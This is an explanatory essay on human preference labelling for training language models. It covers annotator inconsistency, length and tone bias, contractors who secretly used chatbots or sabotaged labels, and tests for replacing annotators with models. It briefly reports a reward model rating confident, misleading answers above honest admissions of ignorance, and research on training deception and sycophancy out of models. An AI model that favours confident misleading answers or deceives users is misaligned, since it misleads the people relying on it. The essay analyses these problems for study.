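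It is also harder to be consistent in ratings than in comparisons. Someone who gives a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next might still reliably prefer it to a rude one. But comparisons can change too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose between two answers to their own questions and repeated some of these choices three days later. In 46 of the repeated cases, they had first called one answer "much better", but they preferred the same answer again in only 34.

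### How inconsistent annotators change the result

In PluriHarms, annotator inconsistency was associated with lower harm ratings, so it didn't cancel out as pure noise mostly would in a large dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median level of inconsistency, and the more consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

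The paper's abstract describes the shift of over 13 points as the effect of filtering, but its detailed results report it as the gap between the two groups. If the groups contributed equally to the average, removing one would move the average by about half the gap, or 6.6 points. That is still a large change for a company deciding what its model should refuse to do.

The verdicts that remain after filtering may not be right. An annotator who rated every prompt at 100 would be perfectly consistent and as strict as possible, so some of the link between consistency and strictness may come from people who used only a narrow part of the scale. Removing the same number of annotators at random would also flip some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering leads to better reward models.

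### Why this is different from cheating

An annotator who cheats by skipping the reading could have given a careful judgment if the company had offered better pay or checked the work better. Other annotators read the responses and still have no settled preference. Offering them more money for a clear answer may only encourage them to invent one. The remedy in their case is to change the task, for instance by allowing "no preference", asking a narrower question, or leaving the pair out of the training data.

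Unstable preferences and careless reading can nevertheless produce labels that look the same. Suppose an annotator reads every pair but has unstable preferences, and so repeats only 68 percent of their choices when the company shows them the same pairs again. A second annotator has perfectly stable preferences but reads only 36 percent of pairs and flips a coin on the rest, and also repeats 68 percent of their choices. An annotator who copies a consistent chatbot would repeat more of their choices than either.

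Peer prediction doesn't separate them either. A conscientious reader with no preference agrees with other people only by chance, so a correlated agreement score doesn't reward the effort. The same person could earn something by choosing the longer response, which gives honest but undecided annotators an incentive to rely on an easy signal such as length.

A company can partly distinguish careless annotators from those with no firm view by looking at where their inconsistencies occur. Annotators who click at random will contradict themselves on all kinds of pairs, including those where one response is plainly worse, while those who read but have no firm view should do so mainly on close pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items. They also found that demographic, psychological and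 behavioural traits explained almost none of the variation between annotators. This is good evidence that the inconsistencies don't come from just a few careless annotators. But annotators who read easy pairs and skim hard ones would leave much the same pattern, so all of them could still be a little careless.

Checking for consistency also doesn't identify annotators who understand the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, each may give the same answers every time and keep disagreeing with the other. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They list five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Clearer instructions might fix ambiguity but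 won't make a subjective question objective. Harvey et al. also warn that annotators can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way.

Constructed preferences may do more damage to a reward model than the other types that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. Random answers to a pair tend to cancel out across annotators, but people who form a view on the spot rely on whatever is most noticeable in the two responses, which may be the same thing for everybody.

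### What length and tone do to a label

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) warn that a response may win because it is fluent, long, confident or well formatted. They cite earlier work on stylistic bias, including *Human feedback is not gold standard*, a 2023 paper by Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo.

Longer responses are often better, so Yang and colleagues tried to separate length from quality. In their main study, lawyers picked the better legal document 67 percent of the time, but the better documents also tended to be longer. The researchers therefore asked lawyers to return and judge 300 more pairs, for which they had regenerated the weaker document, reversing which of the two was longer.

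Yang and colleagues estimate that about 66 percent of the better documents' advantage over chance was associated with length. This assumes that being longer helps a good document as much as being shorter hurts it. If the same share applies to the main study, about 11 of the 17 points by which the lawyers beat chance were associated with length, and the other 6 with everything else. The researchers do not call all of this association bias, because legal analysis that covers exceptions and details needs more words.

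This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the lengths themselves. The participants were also professionals with a median of ten years in practice. They took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, less than half the time they needed to score one document against a detailed list of criteria. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this speed may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer document.

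Elhassan and colleagues studied 26,804 comparisons that doctors and other clinicians made between medical answers by language models. The preferred answers were longer on average. For 5,168 of the comparisons, the clinicians also scored both answers on several qualities, so the researchers could test which quality best predicted the choice. Their measure of fit is 0 when predictions are no better than a coin flip and 1 when they are perfect.

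| What the prediction uses | Fit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.55 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.59 |
| Whether the answer refuses or refers the user elsewhere | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.73 |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than safety does. "Surface" seems too harsh a word, because the clinicians rated clarity and completeness themselves, and judging whether a medical answer is complete requires reading it. The two groups of features also overlap a great deal, since combining them improves the fit by much less than the sum of their separate contributions.

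Other results from the same study are more reassuring. Clinicians chose the answer they had rated as less accurate in only 2 percent of comparisons, and the one they had rated as more harmful in 4 percent. They rated both answers equally accurate in 37 percent of comparisons and equally harmful in 42 percent. A tied rating can't explain the choice, so length and presentation could have had the most influence in these comparisons. Some clinicians may also have picked a winner first and then adjusted their ratings to fit, which would make the ratings look more closely related to the choice than they were.

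Asking annotators for their reasons doesn't settle whether they judged substance or style. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify annotators' short explanations of their choices. Only 5.9 percent mentioned style, which the paper takes as a sign that its instructions to focus on substance had worked. It may be, but annotators who know they should focus on substance will also write about substance. The study also counted length separately from style, as one of the qualities annotators were supposed to consider.

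The evidence on confident tone is thinner. Anthropic told its workers in 2022 that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. A link makes an answer look well sourced, and checking it takes a click. The company then tested a model trained on the workers' labels. The model made three confident mistakes, each time rating a thorough but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. This could reflect the workers' taste for confidence. However, Anthropic's researchers had written the worst of these examples by hand, and the model had been trained only on machine-written responses, so unfamiliar text may have caused its mistakes.

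### Contractors who used AI to train AI

Datasets show what annotators submitted, but the annotators can say more about how they produced it. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published two reports on OpenAI's contractors, based on internal documents and interviews with anonymous workers.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors review real conversations with ChatGPT. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several possible responses. The guidelines require responses to show an understanding of the user's intent, give accurate help, and read as clear, natural and suitably warm, and no answer key could cover all of these qualities.

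A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for having AI do the work. One contractor said people use AI "all the time" and that it is the surest way to lose the job. Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had needed "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job.

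Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies annotators to AI developers. Mercor told 404 Media that it hires experts for their judgment, that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Wang and colleagues also barred their annotators from using language model tools, but let them search the internet.

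Enforcing the rule is harder. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects check other contractors' work, and one of the documents Cox obtained tells them not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools are unreliable. The reviewers may not use AI themselves either. They have to look for a general pattern, such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation or suspiciously fast work. The document also forbids them to tell contractors why they are suspected, since this would help people hide their AI use.

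Most of these signs are in written comments. A preference label is a single click, with no wording or punctuation. If a contractor takes the choice from a chatbot but writes the critique by hand, speed is the only one of these signs left.

Another contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told 404 Media that they chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. This was partly sabotage, and they weren't sure it mattered among so many other raters. This is less dangerous than copying because ordinary statistical methods can deal with it. If a careful annotator in the mixed crowd reversed every label, they would match the considered preference on 25 percent of pairs. If most of the others were careful and worked independently, the Dawid–Skene model would detect the reversal and count the saboteur's votes in reverse.

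Working conditions may encourage annotators to ask a chatbot when they lack the time or training to judge two answers themselves. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by the union's Alphabet branch and the advocacy group TechEquity. Their median pay was $15 an hour. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87 percent said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The union campaigns for better conditions, so it isn't a neutral source, and its respondents may not be typical.

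### How common is it?

The 404 Media reports can't show how many contractors use AI, because they mostly describe people whom reviewers caught. Suppose a project has 10,000 contractors and dismisses 100 of them for using AI. The reviewers may have caught everyone who used it, or only 100 of 2,000 people who did. Some of those dismissed might also be innocent people whose writing resembles a chatbot's.

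Researchers have better estimates of language model use for written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Veselovsky and others, which estimated that 30 to 40 percent of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. It also cites work from 2025 in which 34 percent of participants on Prolific admitted to using them for open-ended questions. Chatbots have become far more capable and popular since 2023, so the earlier estimate mainly shows that the habit started early.

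Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mainly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. Among those with more than five years' experience of such studies, 60 percent had.

This doesn't mean that 44 percent of workers use AI. If only one worker in a hundred used it noticeably, a researcher who had hired 100 people would have a 63 percent chance of coming across at least one. But researchers who noticed nothing may have missed AI use or never looked for it.

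Nearly all of the 44 respondents who found AI-generated answers had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions, most often warnings and attention checks. Of ten who had taken none, five didn't know what to do. Of the 44, 25 excluded the answers, and 13 took no action against the workers. Nine of all 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

Attention checks offer limited protection, because answers written by a language model can pass standard quality checks, as Westwood reported in 2025.

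These studies include no comparable estimate for preference labels, and the rate could be higher or lower. Clicking on a response takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so annotators have less work to avoid. But they still have to read two long answers first, and copying leaves less evidence. The 44 researchers mostly relied on an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, and 28 of them mentioned each one. A preference label has no writing style, and an annotator who suspects they are being timed can wait a few minutes before clicking.

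## Whether human judgment is still the standard

A company that forbids its annotators to use chatbots assumes that a person's label is worth more than a chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues argue that this still holds for work that depends on "human subjectivity or expertise", and that human judgment remains the gold standard for preference labelling and toxicity detection. A better model can catch up with human experts, but when the question is what people prefer, it can't do better than their actual preferences, because any departure from them is a mistake by definition.

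### Beating people and predicting them

When a program can score the results, a model can measurably outperform people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train deception, sycophancy and eight other faults out of a language model. They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the researchers', and giving the agents human ideas as a starting point didn't improve their results.

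If the score had instead measured agreement with the researchers about which method looked best, the agents would have lost a point whenever they found a better method that the researchers didn't recognise. Preference labels are also scored by agreement with human judgment. On the necklace pair, a chatbot might give excellent reasons for choosing the short answer, but if most people read both answers and still prefer the long one, the chatbot is wrong about what people prefer.

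This argument is sound, but it applies to people's preferences rather than annotators' labels. An annotator can misreport their own preference or have tastes that few of the company's users share. The argument also depends on the company trying to find out what people prefer, which isn't always what it is paying for.

### Three jobs an annotator might have

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that companies give annotators, usually without making clear which one they intend.

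Annotators in the role Coyne calls extension apply the designers' judgments to cases the designers don't have time for. The designers decide which labels are correct and can overrule any of them. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they were reluctant to hire applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. A model that predicted the researchers' choices better than contractors did would be a better annotator for this purpose.

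In the evidence role, annotators supply information that the designers lack. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dosage is correct, and a well-informed model could then be more accurate than any annotator. Each label is more like one answer in an opinion poll when the designers want to know a community's view, such as whether people find a word offensive.

In the authority role, annotators make the decision. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose verdict gives the company a reason to act even if the company disagrees with it. Each label is then a vote, and a prediction of how someone would vote can't replace it, even if the prediction is perfect.

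| Role | What sets the target | Could a model replace the annotators? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' judgment | Yes, if it predicts the designers better |
| Evidence of a fact | The fact | Yes, if it is more accurate |
| Evidence of a community's view | The community's view | Partly, but someone has to keep asking the community |
| Authority | The labels themselves | No |

Human labels define the target only when annotators have authority, and paid annotators rarely do. Coyne argues that to have that authority, they would have to be a random or representative selection of the public, and the company would probably have to agree to be bound by their decisions. Contractors whom a vendor picks for their skills, and whose labels the company can overrule, meet neither condition. One of Coyne's two clear examples of the authority role is jury learning, a 2022 method by Mitchell Gordon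 and others that models every annotator separately. Even in jury learning, the designer chooses which groups decide whether a comment is toxic, and in what proportions.

The right role depends on the question. Coyne recommends authority for political controversies but extension for tone, because the company has a right to decide how its product talks. But a single preference label can mix several questions. An annotator comparing two answers about a disputed election may consider accuracy, tone and whether a chatbot should take sides, but record only one overall preference. Coyne therefore recommends labeling different qualities separately and collecting those labels in different ways.

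OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to ensure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whose idea of harmless to apply. Coyne suggests that vague instructions like this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

The annotators' role also affects which checks make sense. Comparing their labels with the designers' own suits the extension role. Measuring agreement between annotators suits extension and questions of fact. Coyne advises against both checks when the aim is to learn a community's views or to let annotators decide, because people will legitimately differ. Harvey and colleagues also note that agreement isn't necessarily meaningful for preference-based tasks.

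Coyne's advice seems too strict for golden questions. If nearly everyone would reject a response, asking about it tests whether annotators are paying attention without testing their opinions. Golden questions become a problem when a company uses contested pairs as tests, drops the annotators who disagree with it, and presents the remaining labels as the public's choice. Coyne warns that the company would then seem to have handed over responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping most of it.

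The harm from copying a chatbot's answer also depends on the annotator's role. If the annotator is standing in for the designers and the chatbot's answer is what they would have chosen, the designers have lost only the money they paid for a person's time. If the annotator is a respondent in an opinion poll, the poll is missing that person's answer. If the annotator has the authority to decide which response is better, a copied label arguably has no standing even if it matches what the annotator would have chosen, because nobody entitled to make the decision made it.

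### Why high agreement doesn't settle the matter

Suppose that on every pair in a dataset, 80 percent of people prefer one response, which we can call A. Two people chosen at random agree if both choose A or both choose the other response:

$$0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$$

A model that always names the majority's choice agrees with a random person 80 percent of the time, more often than people agree with each other, even though it has only learned which response is more popular. GPT-4's preference labels shared more information with a person's than two experts' labels shared with each other. This may have happened for the same reason, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 had better taste than the experts.

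The model's labels also leave out how much people disagree. If the company trains a reward model on labels from many people, 80 percent of which favour A, the Bradley–Terry formula fits them best with a gap in scores of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. If it trains on the other model's labels, which all favour A, a wider gap always reduces the penalty, so the labels set no limit on the gap. The reward model then can't distinguish a pair on which one person in five disagrees from a pair on which nobody does.

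If 80 percent of people prefer response A, a model that chooses A at random 80 percent of the time imitates them more faithfully than one that always chooses A. But it would agree with a randomly chosen person only 68 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the other model, so a company that ranked models by agreement would rank it lower.

Even a company that only wants to know the majority's choice depends on human judgment, because the model has to learn that choice from people, and their preferences can change. If only 40 percent still prefer A a year later, two random people will agree 52 percent of the time, while a model that keeps naming A will agree with a random person 40 percent of the time. The company would have to ask people again to find this out. And if people have no settled preference, as with many of the contradictory scores in PRISM, there is little for a model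 to predict.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) offer a formal way to make this decision in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, compare that person's label and the model's label with the labels of the remaining annotators.
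2. Calculate the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does, $\rho^h$. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f>\rho^h-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being cheaper. The researchers used values from 0.1 to 0.2.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

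Suppose there are three annotators, preferences split 80 to 20, and a model always picks the majority's choice. The model matches two of the annotators at least as well as the third does on 99.2 percent of pairs. The third annotator does at least as well as the model on 87.2 percent. With a large enough dataset, the model would pass the test even without the allowance. Calderon and colleagues prove that for labels like these, a judge that always gives the majority vote is the best possible under their test.

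They tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some style of prompt. The dataset closest to preference labelling was MT-Bench, in which experts compared two conversations with chatbots. With plain prompts, no model passed against any of the three experts. But GPT-4o, the best of the six, matched the majority label 68 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 66 percent of the time, so someone comparing only those two numbers might have replaced the experts with GPT-4o.

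However, the failure on MT-Bench isn't strong evidence against the models. The test used 120 pairs with about two labels each, so leaving out one expert usually left only one label for comparison. A test this small can easily fail a good model. All six models also date from 2024 or earlier.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to datasets where different people label different items, which is common in preference labelling. The test repeatedly draws small panels of human labels, replaces one label per item with the model's, and measures how much agreement within the panels changes. By default, a model passes if the test can rule out a rise in disagreement of more than about 10 percent. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35 percent), rising to 47 percent with the best prompt for each combination. Whether a model passed depended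 mainly on the task.

Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass the test overall while failing to match a smaller group of annotators, so they suggest testing each group separately. They also recommend using the test only where human agreement is clearly above chance, because the labels then contain a shared signal worth preserving.

But that signal could be length. Two annotators who judge by length and misjudge it one time in ten agree on 82 percent of pairs, well above chance. A program that counts words agrees with each of them on 90 percent. Replacing one label in a panel of three with the program's answer raises average agreement from 82 to about 87 percent, so the program passes the test. If the annotators all copied the same chatbot, that chatbot passes too. Before a company can use the test to replace its annotators, it has to know that they were careful, which it couldn't observe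 in the first place.

### AI feedback, written principles and automatic checks

Developers started replacing human labels before these tests existed. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model chooses between the responses, and the rest of the training is much the same. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared models trained on human labels with models trained on AI labels, and human evaluators judged them about equally good. Human judgment was therefore still the standard for whether the training had worked, even when a model supplied the labels.

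Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, gives the labelling model written principles to apply. Coyne sees this as a mixture of roles. The designers choose the principles, which are usually specific enough to express some of their preferences. The model then judges whether a response fits a principle, using word meanings learned from the enormous amount of human writing in its training data. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group of outsiders, rather than the designers, chooses the principles.

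Choosing principles seems a better use of public authority than labelling pairs of responses, because a representative group can properly discuss a short list of principles but not 10,000 comparisons. The group would still need to look at particular responses to check that the model applies the principles as the group intended.

In 2024, Lester Miranda and colleagues proposed a compromise that uses both human and AI labels. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mix of the two, and used its predictions to decide which pairs to send to people. The chosen mix produced better reward models than either source alone. Prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns benefited most from human labels. This suggests that the practical question is which pairs still need a person, although we can't tell from a benchmark score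 whose preferences the resulting model serves.

Anthropic's research in 2026 shows a similar division of labour. For faults that benchmarks can measure, Chen, Wen and Kirchner use the benchmark to determine whether a fix works, which they point out avoids relying on fallible human judgment. For tasks that are hardest to check, Baig, Joren and Benton write in *TASTE* (2026) that "we have to use human judgment as ground truth". OpenAI was still paying contractors to rate ChatGPT's responses in September 2026, according to documents that 404 Media obtained, but this doesn't show how much the ratings influence the finished model.

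Automatic checks don't remove human judgment either. Before a program can count how often a model deceives users or helps with harmful requests, the people designing the benchmark have to decide what counts as deception or harm. They make that judgment when they design the benchmark instead of each time they see a response. In Coyne's terms this is extension, and any mistake the designers make affects every score.

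### Research judgment as a rival

People might still set the standard for deciding which research is worth doing, as well as for preference labelling. TASTE tests how well models can judge which research is worth doing.

Baig and colleagues had a language model write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them, four to each proposal. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team used these scores to build a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals, keeping only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

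To estimate human performance, the team compared these labels with scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the label. The scores agreed with the labels 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels on 60 percent of pairs. Almost every other model was close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues caution that with so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so the models are hard to rank.

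The 77 percent figure is fairer than agreement rates from datasets that discard dissenting labels, because the team selected pairs by one researcher's confidence and then asked whether others agreed. But these pairs were unusually clear cases. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed on only 53 percent of comparisons, little better than chance, so one expert's first impression is not a gold standard for research judgment. Agreement rose to 68 percent with strong confidence and discussion.

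Some of the models' errors also have little to do with taste. Each proposal responded to a question, and the instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall score, it matched them on about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals responded to the same question. A score that far below chance suggests the model was consistently using a different criterion. When the team hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on these 18 pairs.

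TASTE also can't show that a model has better judgment than the researchers. If the researchers' labels were right about which proposal is more productive 70 percent of the time, a model that was always right would score 70 percent, below the researchers' own 77 percent.

Models look much stronger when they are judged by results. *TasteVal* (2026) scores decisions about experiments by a measurable outcome, and its best model beat the expert baseline. The evidence is more mixed for choosing what to study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

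*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from six models with papers that researchers published in 2026. In blinded reviews, experts rated the models' proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. A reviewer who judged by presentation would therefore have seen a smaller gap than one who judged by expected success.

An expert's estimate of whether research will succeed is a forecast that later results will test. Human judgment is the standard only until those results arrive, so the estimate is a matter of expertise, not subjectivity. Preference labels are different because no later result will show which answer about the necklace people should have preferred.

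### Creative work and toxicity

Judging creative work is part of preference labelling. A company that asks which of two goldfish poems people enjoy more is asking for a preference label, so the argument about predicting people applies in full. If it asks which poem is better in a way that most readers might miss, a skilled critic may be a better judge than the public. There is no obvious reason why a model could never become a better judge than the critic, but it also isn't obvious how anyone would prove that it had.

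The case for human judgment as the standard is stronger for toxicity, and in one respect stronger than it is for preference labelling. A person choosing between two answers about a necklace speaks mainly for themselves and for users like them. A decision about which insults a chatbot may repeat affects many people who will never use the chatbot, so the public has a better claim to make that decision. Coyne also argues that people in a particular situation can often recognise harms that outsiders miss. A typical annotator may therefore be a poor judge of a comment about a group they don't belong to.

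Agreement is even less useful as a measure of quality when annotators disagree with one another. Gordon and colleagues point out that a toxicity classifier scores lower when the measure properly counts the labels of minority groups, because no classifier can agree with everyone. A model that always predicts the majority's view would score high on the usual measure while ignoring the people the comments target.

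Some toxicity labelling doesn't depend on anyone's values. In 2022, DeepMind asked annotators whether responses broke specific rules, including one against giving financial advice. Once a company has chosen such a rule, a model may apply it as well as a person. The case for human authority is strongest in choosing the rule and in judging disputed comments that the rule doesn't settle.
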